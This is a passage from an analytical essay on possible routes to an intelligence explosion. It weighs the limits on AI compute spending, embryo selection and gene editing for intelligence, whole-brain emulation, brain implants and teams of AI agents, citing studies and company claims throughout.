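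Debt lets companies buy chips before they have earned the money, which speeds up the revenue loop for as long as lenders expect the loop to work. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6% interest and buys chips that lose a quarter of their value in the first year. It has to earn about $31 billion that year, after running costs, to break even. Even if its models improve as planned, lenders may refuse to finance the next purchase if customers are slow to pay for them.

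The loop can then run backwards, with lower expected revenue leading to less compute and slower progress. Investors already worry about this. Ganglani reports that, despite record profits, SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since their mid-year peak because of doubts about returns and bottlenecks in building data centres. The Bank of Korea estimated that if large American technology companies cut their spending on AI infrastructure, South Korean exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of its forecast.

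### Running out of GDP

Even if lenders stay confident, spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is nearing $1 trillion a year and that much faster growth would require dramatic economic changes.

A rough calculation shows how soon this limit could matter. New computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so spending has to grow by:

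**2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7 times a year**

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Starting from $1 trillion, spending would reach a tenth of world output in about five years and all of it in under ten, even if the world economy kept growing at 3% a year. The exact dates depend on whether the cost of buildings and power rises in line with the cost of chips, but either way spending couldn't keep growing at this rate for long.

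At some point, spending on AI has to stop rising as a share of GDP. If GDP then grows by 3% a year and chips keep improving at the recent rate, new computing capacity grows only about 1.5-fold a year (1.03 × 1.49). Software research would also slow to the extent that it depends on ever larger training runs.

But AI could make the economy grow much faster. If GDP grew by 30% a year and the same share of it went to AI, new capacity would rise about 1.9-fold a year. Growth that fast would require AI to be useful in most kinds of work, including physical work, so the revenue loop depends on broad skills that the software loop doesn't need.

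AI could also become much better at improving chips. If performance per dollar tripled every year, capacity would triple every year on a constant budget. The limit on spending therefore constrains chip production much more than it constrains improvements in chip technology.

### What robots would have to do

Robots could remove the labour shortage behind many of these limits, but only if they did nearly all the work. They would have to extract and refine materials, build power plants and factories, maintain the equipment, and make more robots. Forethought points out that automating the final assembly of a factory would bring benefits fairly soon. It would take much longer to automate the whole supply chain behind it, including the tools used to build the machines that make ASML's equipment.

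An automated industry's growth would depend on how quickly its robots and everything they rely on could double. If that took one year, the industry could grow about a thousandfold in a decade with no extra human workers. New AI computing capacity already doubles every nine months, so robots wouldn't speed up the supply of chips at first. But they would allow fast growth to continue past the point where it would otherwise run out of workers and GDP, because they would enlarge the economy instead of taking a growing share of it.

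Forethought argues that doubling times could eventually be very short. Fruit flies double their numbers, and so their total brain tissue, in days, so physics allows things that compute to multiply in days rather than years. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, as Forethought acknowledges, and a fly doesn't need a supply chain that spans several continents. The comparison is therefore little help in predicting how fast robots could build a chip factory.

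In the short run, robots could make the shortages worse. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* cites an estimate by the memory maker Micron that a humanoid robot could need at least 200 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a dozen ordinary laptops. Building the first large robot workforce would therefore take memory that data centres also need, before the robots had built any factories to make more.

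## Could genetic selection or editing start an explosion?

Genetic enhancement could eventually make people much more intelligent, but it is a poor candidate for an explosion because each enhanced generation must grow up before it can improve the next. A person takes about twenty-five years to become a researcher, which is longer than it takes to build a chip factory. The methods parents can buy today also have small effects. Choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 7 IQ points on average, according to one seller's own figures. Much larger changes would require either precise edits at a hundred or more places in the genome or eggs and sperm grown from human stem cells, which no laboratory has yet brought to maturity.

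### Choosing the best of ten

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. It then implants the embryo with the highest score. This selects among the combinations of the parents' genes already present in the embryos, without changing any embryo's DNA.

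The average benefit depends on two numbers:

**expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × spread of predicted scores among siblings**

If the embryos' genetic potential for IQ follows a bell curve, the higher of two embryos is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above it. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), so choosing the best of ten would gain an average of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

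The spread depends on how accurate the score is. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, and about half of the genetic variation is between siblings in the same family, so:

**spread = 15 × accuracy × √½**

Accuracy here is the correlation between the score and IQ. A 7.5-point spread needs an accuracy of about 0.71, which means the score explains half of all variation in IQ. No existing score is nearly that accurate. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, puts the spread of siblings' actual IQs at 7 to 11 points, so the assumption requires the score to predict most of the differences between siblings.

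The table applies the formula to that assumption and to two real scores.

| Embryos | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (7.5-point spread) | 2019 score (2.2-point spread) | Nucleus's 2026 score, as claimed (4.6-point spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 11.6 |

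Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain from selection. Doubling the gain from selecting among ten embryos would take nearly 600, and a typical IVF cycle yields about five. Some of those won't lead to a birth, so the effective number is lower.

### How accurate are the scores?

The 2019 column comes from *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019). Their score explained 4.3% of the variation in cognitive ability among young Greek men. They paired people's genomes at random and simulated the embryos each couple might have. Choosing among five embryos gained an average of about 2.5 IQ points, and choosing among ten gained about 3, close to what the formula gives.

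Scores have improved since then, mostly because geneticists have more data. In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics, an American embryo-screening company, announced a score that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points." According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who skip the test get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain from screening is half as large, or about 7 points.

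The company's arithmetic is consistent. The company says the score explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings, which implies an accuracy of 0.44 and a spread of 4.6 points. But that 19% includes a correction for measurement error in the test, a short set of verbal and numerical questions that volunteers took for UK Biobank, a large British health study. The correction makes sense if parents care about underlying ability, but it makes the result depend on an estimate of how unreliable the test is. Another recent score correlates at about 0.36 with siblings' actual results on the same test, and at 0.46 after a similar correction. For the best of ten embryos, the first correlation implies a gain of 5.8 points and the second a gain of 7.4.

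Testing scores on siblings is essential. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the group behind the 2019 estimates, explains that some of the scores' accuracy among unrelated people comes from differences in ancestry and upbringing. Embryos from one couple share both, so that part of the accuracy disappears. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop within families than the newest commercial validations suggest. Companies keep their methods secret, so outside researchers can't rebuild the scores to find out why the results differ.

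Even if the predicted average is correct, one child's result can be far from it. Karavani and colleagues give an example in which a couple of average intelligence choose from ten embryos, using a genetic score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range is 88 to 125, with about a one-in-four chance of being below 100. They also tested scores for height, which is easier to predict, in real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

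Choosing embryos by Nucleus's score could produce the advertised average gain and still miss the smartest embryo most of the time, which helps explain a dispute over the company's advertising. A week before the September launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

The scores don't have much room left to improve either. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the effect of common genetic variants on cognitive ability. A perfect score for those variants would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 7 points to only about 9. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, found the same 9-point limit using 2016 data. Going further would require measuring the effects of rare variants, which takes far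 larger studies because few people carry each one.

### Breeding generations in the laboratory

Selection becomes much more powerful when the winners of one round are the parents of the next. In iterated embryo selection, as LessWrong's *iterated embryo selection* describes it, a laboratory would:

1. collect stem cells from several donors and turn them into eggs and sperm
2. fertilise the eggs and sequence the resulting embryos
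3. keep the embryos with the most desirable variants, and turn their cells into new eggs and sperm
4. repeat until an embryo is good enough to implant.

The philosopher Sparrow (2013) called this "in vitro eugenics" because it would involve selectively breeding several generations of humans without anyone being born in between.

If both parents in each round are the best of ten, and the score is as good as Nucleus claims, each round adds about 7 points, so five rounds would add about 35. A clinic would have to choose from tens of trillions of embryos to get the same result in one step. Under Shulman and Bostrom's more generous assumption, five rounds would add at most 58 points.

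Both totals are too high, because they assume that every round works as well as the first. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, since later embryos increasingly carry the same favourable variants. The score also becomes less accurate as each generation reshuffles the DNA. Most of the variants it counts don't affect intelligence but are usually inherited with nearby ones that do, and the reshuffling separates some of them. Still, even half the calculated gain would be far more than ordinary embryo selection can achieve. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large ones.

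The missing step is making those eggs and sperm. It works in mice. In 2016, the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi's group turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. The eggs produced healthy, fertile pups. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) reports the nearest human equivalent. The Californian start-up says it turned blood cells into stem cells and grew them into miniature ovaries containing primary oocytes, an early stage of egg. It has not yet grown the oocytes to maturity. Business Standard's *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* reports that Conception's chief executive considers clinical trials a long way off.

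Research on sperm is at a similar stage. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes work at the University of Pennsylvania in which human cells transplanted into mice became early sperm cells. Some started the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes, but none matured.

As a shortcut, researchers in Oregon removed the nucleus from a donated egg, replaced it with one from a skin cell, and made the egg discard half of its chromosomes so that a sperm could fertilise it. Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025) reports that about ten of the resulting embryos survived for several days in the laboratory but had numerous abnormalities. One of the researchers, Paula Amato, thinks patients will have to wait at least ten years. The method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it suits infertile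 couples better than a breeding programme that needs eggs in every round.

### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing could add variants that neither parent has, but a large gain in intelligence could take many edits. Suppose 10,000 variants contribute equally to intelligence, both versions of each are equally common, and together they explain half of the variation in IQ. Changing one letter of DNA then adds about 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points takes 100 correct changes. In reality, some variants have larger effects than others, and editing those first would reduce the number. But geneticists often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants, usually inherited together, has the effect, and editing the wrong one would not raise intelligence.

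Until recently, gene-editing tools were too destructive to use on embryos. CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known gene editor, cuts both strands of the DNA. Early human embryos are bad at repairing such cuts and can lose large pieces of a chromosome or a whole one. Base editors are less destructive because they nick only one strand and chemically convert one DNA letter into another.

In June 2026, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues reported using a base editor on human embryos (*Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*). They targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two neighbouring genes for fetal haemoglobin. When they edited both sites at once, 76% of the cells they tested had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, and 52% and 68% had it in both copies of the two haemoglobin genes, respectively. They found the targeted chromosomes intact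 in all 117 cells they checked for damage.

Other results were less encouraging. None of the 19 embryos given RNA instructions for making the editor developed past the earliest stage, but about a third of those given the finished protein reached the later stages. In seven of the nine early embryos with enough cells to compare, the edits differed from cell to cell. This variation, called mosaicism, is a serious problem for screening because the few cells a clinic tests may not match the rest of the embryo.

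Scaling this up to intelligence would be hard because small error rates add up over many edits. If each edit has a 1% chance of causing an unwanted change, 100 edits have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Every new target would also need its own testing. The haemoglobin edits sometimes inserted extra DNA letters, but the researchers found no such errors in the PCSK9-edited cells they sequenced individually. Making eggs from stem cells would also help here, because a laboratory could edit the stem cells in batches, discard the damaged ones, and make an egg only from a cell whose whole genome it had checked.

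The Columbia University group chose its two targets because other researchers had already studied them well, and neither is related to intelligence. The Center for Genetics and Society points out that the preprint ends with a caveat about clinical use. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Nucleus will fund the next stage of the research, and a Nucleus executive is a co-author. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* describes scientists' concern that the United States is becoming more accepting of editing for enhancement.

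### Side effects, ancestry and untested genomes

Many variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for intelligence may also select for something unwanted. Carmi Lab warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. Recent evidence on autism from more than 5,000 American children aged 9 and 10 is more reassuring. Those with higher cognitive scores had no more autistic traits than others, and slightly fewer symptoms of ADHD. Parents could also choose an embryo on a combination of scores, although each extra trait reduces the gain in the others. This is adequate reassurance for a single round of selection, which has small effects, but side effects too weak to notice in ordinary families could accumulate over five rounds of laboratory breeding or a hundred edits.

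The scores also work much better for some families than for others. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that a score predicts best in populations that resemble the one it came from, and most people in the underlying studies have European ancestry. One recent cognitive score kept about two-thirds of its predictive strength in African Americans and roughly 60% in East Asian Americans, though the second figure is based on only 136 children. Larger studies in other populations should fix much of this, so the problem limits who benefits more than what the technology can eventually do.

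A deeper problem is that nobody knows whether polygenic scores still work for a genome unlike any that has existed. A polygenic score is a sum of effects that geneticists estimated from people within the normal range. There is some evidence that the sum holds up at the edge of that range. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall NBA player whose score for height was more than four standard deviations above average. Defenders of iterated selection can also point out that breeders have pushed traits such as the growth rate of chickens far beyond anything in the original flocks.

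The farming comparison also supports the sceptics. Fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems, which breeders discovered because they raised every generation. Laboratory breeding would skip that check. After five rounds, the first person born would have parents, grandparents and great-grandparents who were never more than embryos. A cautious programme would stop after one or two rounds and wait to see how the children turned out, but it would lose most of its speed.

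A critic of the Columbia work told The New York Times that some harms from editing might not appear until after birth. The child can't consent to that risk. Defenders reply that no child consents to being conceived or to how its parents raise it, and that an embryo passed over in selection would have become a different person, not a less fortunate version of the child who was born. That reply works for selection but not for editing, because editing changes an embryo that could have grown up without the edit, and any mistakes can pass to its descendants.

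Laws on embryo screening differ widely. Progress Educational Trust's *genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* notes that British law, as of 2019, allowed it only to prevent serious inherited disease. The United States allows companies to sell embryo scores for intelligence, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* argues that the country badly needs to regulate these scores. In December 2025, committees of the main professional body for American fertility doctors concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all.

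Public opinion could change faster than the science. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but rose dramatically afterwards.

### A loop with a childhood in it

Even if all these problems were solved, each cycle of smarter people developing better enhancement would take a human generation. A child whose parents choose an embryo in 2026 will be 25 in 2051. In the same period, software that improved itself in three-month cycles would complete a hundred of them.

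If the first generation gained 7 points and each later one gained 50% more than the one before, the total gain after four generations would be 57 points. Progress would have accelerated at every step, but it would have taken a century, which is far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

Iterated selection in the laboratory would not remove this delay. If each round took a year, five rounds would produce a much more intelligent child in about six years instead of more than a century. But embryos can't do research, so all five rounds would use the methods that existed at the start, apart from whatever ordinary scientists discovered in the meantime. The child could improve those methods only after growing up. Iterated selection would therefore increase the intelligence gained in each cycle without making the cycle much shorter.

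The early turns would also be weak, because few people would take part. Suppose 1% of all babies came from embryo selection and gained 7 IQ points on average. The share of those babies with an IQ above 145 would rise about fourfold, from 1 in 740 to 1 in 180, but the number of such people in the whole generation would rise by only 3%. Iterated selection could produce people far above that level, and a few exceptional scientists might matter more than their number suggests. But AI research would have continued for another quarter of a century by the time they could contribute. Chalmers suspects that enhanced brains would be at best a first stage, and on this timetable even that seems to overstate their role.

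### Enhancing adults

A treatment that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Gene editing in adults is already possible for some diseases. Live in the Future describes a trial of VERVE-102, a base-editing drug that targets PCSK9, the same gene as in the Columbia experiments. A single infusion cut LDL cholesterol by 62% in 35 patients with an inherited form of high cholesterol, and the effect lasted more than a year without serious side effects from the treatment.

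Intelligence is a much harder target. The drug changes one gene in the liver, which readily takes up particles from the blood. To raise intelligence, a treatment would have to get past the barrier that protects the brain, reach billions of neurons and change a large number of genes in each. Many of the relevant variants probably act while the brain is developing, so editing them in an adult might have little effect. No trial has shown that gene editing makes a healthy adult more intelligent.

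Drugs reach the brain more easily, but in trials on healthy adults, stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil have produced only small, inconsistent improvements, mostly in attention and some kinds of memory. They help tired people more than rested ones. The gains also don't compound, because taking modafinil doesn't make a scientist noticeably better at inventing a better drug, and larger doses soon bring more side effects than benefits.

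A much better drug or edit is possible in principle, and biology doesn't require a twenty-year wait between adult treatments. But each new treatment would need trials to show that it was safe and that its benefit lasted, and such trials take years even for a drug that changes a single gene. A feedback loop that relied on enhancing adults would therefore run faster than one that relied on enhancing children, but probably no faster than one that relied on chip factories.

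## Could brain emulation, brain implants or groups of minds do it?

Groups of AI agents could contribute to an intelligence explosion soon, because developers already build them and can copy their members at will. An emulated human brain would also be software, so it could be copied just as quickly. But nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm with 302 neurons, and a human emulation is probably decades away. Brain implants are the weakest candidate, because they speed up communication much more than thought.

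### Turning a brain into software

Emulating an adult's brain would avoid the wait for an enhanced child to grow up. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three steps:

1. Scan a preserved brain in enough detail to show its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
2. Reconstruct the network from the images by tracing each neuron, finding its connections and estimating how it responds to signals.
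3. Simulate the network on a computer, together with a body and surroundings for it to interact with.

In principle, people could emulate a brain without understanding how intelligence works, as long as they knew what its parts are and how each one changes from moment to moment. This assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a model can ignore everything below some level of detail and still behave like the original. Emulation is an enormous engineering project if that level is the neuron and its synapses, but it may never be practical if the model has to include individual molecules.

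Imitating a person well is not enough to emulate their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would contain the memory of that event because it would reproduce the brain processes that produced the diary.

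### What laboratories have mapped

The largest complete map of a nervous system so far is of a male fruit fly, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

The largest detailed reconstruction of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers have also scanned a cubic millimetre of human cortex, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons have been fully checked.

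The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm project, which finished in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches, and Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that checking a single rodent neuron costs about $1,000. A billion-dollar budget would allow about $10 for each neuron in a mouse brain and one cent for each in a human brain. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, cuts the amount of human checking about 80-fold, which could make a mouse brain map affordable, but a human brain map would still be far too expensive.

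| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | Schons's estimate for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete | About half | None given |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Three to eight years |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | 2030s, for about $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples | Late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars |

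Schons calls the mouse and human estimates optimistic. He says either project could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50.

### Why a wiring map isn't enough

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for almost forty years but still can't emulate the worm. The diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of what determines their behaviour, such as how strongly each synapse acts. Researchers can estimate the missing values by recording neurons in a living animal, but the best recordings capture only half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes at a time, partly because the worm moves. Researchers don't expect to record every neuron in a mammal's brain soon. Emulating one would therefore require inferring what neurons do from how they look and which molecules they contain, a method that Schons considers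 promising but speculative.

Computers are closer to adequate. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of the brain's speed. But the simulation wasn't a copy of a brain, because they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

Claims of success with small animals also warrant caution. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems announced a complete fruit fly emulation in a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model was based on a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, which linked the brain to the body. The 2024 model reproduced feeding and grooming fairly well, but most of the virtual brain was switched off and the model could not learn.

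Learning is probably the hardest problem for an emulation meant to do research. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 essay written with an AI system's help, notes that most brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a memory, so it would forget each experiment before it could plan the next. The changes that store memories over hours and days depend on genes, hormones and proteins, which neuroscientists understand much less well than electrical signals. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these changes might resemble a person on a powerful drug.

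### What a working emulation could do

If someone solved these problems, the feedback loop could be very strong. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) that the supply of skilled workers limits economic growth today, because factories can make machines much faster than families and schools can raise and train people to use them. Emulated workers would be files that can be copied, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories made computers to run them. Hanson thinks the economy might then double every month or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. In *The Age of Em*, he imagines training one emulation for a job and then copying it a million times.

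For research, this would be the same labour explosion as with AI researchers, and it would accelerate under the same condition. An important advantage over present AI is that emulations would start with every skill of the person scanned, so they could do the research tasks that AI can't.

Hanson's monthly doubling seems too fast, at least to begin with. It requires factories that can build their own equivalent within a month, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Unlimited engineers would shorten that time, but nobody has shown that they could cut it to weeks.

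The first emulations would also need a lot of hardware. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At 20,000 chips each, all the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 could have run about 750 emulations. By contrast, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run about 20 million AI researchers once expert-level systems exist.

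Estimates of how fast emulations could run also differ. Hanson has suggested that they could run up to a thousand times as fast as people, and Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* mentions factors of thousands or millions. The 2026 essay puts the limit on current chips at about five times human speed. A detailed model has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each update, and the arithmetic takes about 11 of those, before the chips exchange any data. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the arithmetic.

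These hardware limits will probably matter less by the time anyone can scan a human brain. If AI computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's chips could run a million emulations after about eight years, well before the late 2040s, though that would be hard to pay for. Scanning and learning are therefore the main obstacles.

Even a million emulations might speed up research less than their number suggests. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish* that progress has tended to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. At that rate, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. In the same post, he predicted that human-level AI would take centuries by ordinary methods and that emulations would arrive long before it, which now looks unlikely.

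### What implants do for patients

A brain-computer interface picks up electrical signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a computer. It would create a feedback loop if people with implants became better at designing implants. So far, implants have restored abilities that patients had lost.

Brain implants have had their best results in speech. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes a study, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, in which Casey Harrell used a speech implant at home. Harrell has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. Particle News' *Brain implant lets man with ALS speak and use a computer* reports that he used the device almost daily for nearly two years and produced almost 2 million words, at an average of 56 a minute. In controlled tests,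 the system got more than 99% of words right.

Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Paralyzed People* describes a device that lets paralysed people type by attempting to move their fingers. One participant reached 22 words a minute with an error rate of 1.6%, according to Live in the Future. That is about four-fifths as fast as people his age type on a phone.

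Brain implants have caught up with hands for moving a cursor. People using a mouse convey about 8 to 10 bits of information per second, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several of Neuralink's 21 users have exceeded that range. Paradromics, a competitor, announces more than 200 bits per second in *Think Fast*, but Live in the Future's *421 Electrodes Just Outperformed 1,024* notes that this was a preclinical test. The test measured how much information the device can carry, and a person may not be able to produce useful instructions at that rate.

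### Would a faster connection make anyone smarter?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that brain implants would do little to bring about an intelligence explosion. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to making sense of them. A cable into the cortex could deliver more data, but the brain would still have to understand it. Thoughts are also hard to transfer directly because each brain stores ideas in its own way, a problem people already solve without surgery by using language.

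Faster output would help a little. Suppose a scientist types 2,000 words in an eight-hour day. At 40 words a minute, that takes 50 minutes. At 140 words a minute, the conversational speed Neuralink is aiming for, it would take 14. The implant would save 36 minutes, or 7.5% of the working day, and dictation software could already save much of that.

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, and others who hope for a closer union with AI reply that this argument treats the computer as a separate tool. They expect a fast, permanent connection to make AI feel like another part of the mind, which a person could draw on as easily as memory. Bostrom takes seriously a version in which the brain gradually learns to use the device by itself. Some evidence suggests that brains and decoders adapt to each other quickly. One Neuralink user passed 10 bits per second within his first week, but he was controlling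 a cursor, a task close to what the motor cortex already does. No implant has let a person use an AI system's knowledge without reading, hearing or otherwise sensing it.

If such a union worked, most of the improvement would come from the AI. Developers could replace the software every few months while the brain stayed much the same, so the person would increasingly slow the pair down. New implants also take longer to develop than new software. Harrell had his surgery in July 2023, and the results of his home use appeared almost three years later.

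### When groups outthink their members

A company can design and build an airliner, which no single person could do. A group that also finds better tools and better ways of organising itself becomes more capable of finding further improvements, which creates a feedback loop.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), also published in *Science*, that intelligence has always grown this way. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones learned. Writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and think that designing institutions for these agents matters as much as designing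 the agents.

Their history is persuasive about where human abilities came from, but it gives little evidence about speed. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Better-organised societies did grow far faster, but the transitions between eras were thousands of years apart, and growth within each era was fairly steady.

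Larger groups can also be more inventive per person. Hanson cites research in which cities with twice the population produced 21% more patents per person, or about 2.4 times as many in total. Some of this is presumably because inventive people move to big cities. Either way, a company with enough chips can double its number of AI agents in an afternoon, much faster than a city can double its number of inventors.

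### Copies that talk to each other

Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to members working in parallel and knowing different things. Copies of one AI model can clearly work in parallel, but how far they can differ in what they know is an open question. Most agents today differ only in their instructions, so the gains from combining them tend to come from parallel work.

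Groups of AIs may be easier to manage than groups of people. A human chief executive can't talk to 10,000 employees, so large companies need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. An AI executive could communicate with every worker directly.

Adding agents is not enough to create a feedback loop, though. Specialisation would have to save enough resources to create further specialists. Genewein and colleagues don't know whether this process will be a major or minor part of AI's self-improvement.

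A single model may get some of the benefits of a group by generating a debate itself. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models often write out something like a debate between several points of view, although their training rewarded only correct answers. Amplifying the debate made the models more accurate, which supports the claim that disagreement improves reasoning.

### When more agents help

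The most careful measurements come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations, and gave every arrangement the same tools and total compute. The results depended heavily on the task:

- On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent.
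- On web research, agents that talked to each other as equals did 9% better.
- On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.

Teams lose performance because each member sees only part of the problem and has to compress what it knows into messages, whereas a single agent has its whole history available. Agents working independently also amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

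A simple calculation shows how coordination can cancel the gain. Suppose each of n agents produces one unit of work, but every pair has to stay in touch, which costs 1% of a unit:

**output = n − 0.01 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2**

Ten agents produce about 9.6 units and 100 produce about 50. Beyond 100, each new agent reduces total output, and 200 agents produce only one unit. A coordinator reduces the number of connections to one per agent but can become overloaded.

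Other researchers have found similar limits. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites four studies in which the benefit of adding agents levelled off or reversed. It lists repetitive output, too little diversity and rising coordination overhead as explanations.

Kim and colleagues' results don't rule out an explosion driven by large groups. The study held total compute fixed, so each agent in a larger team had less to work with, but an explosion would add compute along with agents. A developer could also give step-by-step problems to a single agent and use teams only for work that is easy to divide. The tests used models from 2025, and the statistical model summarising the results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

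Extra agents would speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. A group could sustain an explosion only if its members also kept getting better, or if each generation of agents found ways to coordinate a larger group than the previous generation could. Nobody has yet measured whether coordination improves in this way.

### How the routes affect each other

AI is already speeding up brain research, as PATHFINDER shows, but Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process. Chemistry limits how quickly tissue can be prepared, and many steps have to happen in order. The 2026 essay estimates that even superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more realistically a year or longer, to produce the first human emulation. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and a cautious team would emulate a mouse first.

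A year is still far less than the decades Schons expects. AI could therefore make emulation possible much sooner, but the emulations would arrive after that AI and would probably be slower and more expensive than it. Better AI could likewise identify which DNA variants affect intelligence and design safer ways to edit them, but the children would still need years to grow up.

Help in the other direction, from biology to AI, looks weaker. Genetically enhanced children would grow up too late to affect AI research soon, but brain research could contribute earlier if it revealed how people learn from so little data. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* lists more efficient learning in AI among the possible benefits of emulation. Hanson doubts that studying brain circuits would help much, comparing it to learning programming from someone else's tangled code, and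 expects it to speed up AI research by less than a factor of two. The 2026 essay estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, though this is a rough average and a single discovery about learning could bring it forward by much more.

The biological routes would matter most if AI stalled for decades, either because it never mastered some part of research or because governments stopped its development. Enhanced or emulated scientists might then do the work that AI couldn't. Emulation would be a way around a ban that covered only artificial systems, but limits on computing power would restrain emulation too, because it would need the same chips as AI.

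## When could an explosion start, and how fast would it be?

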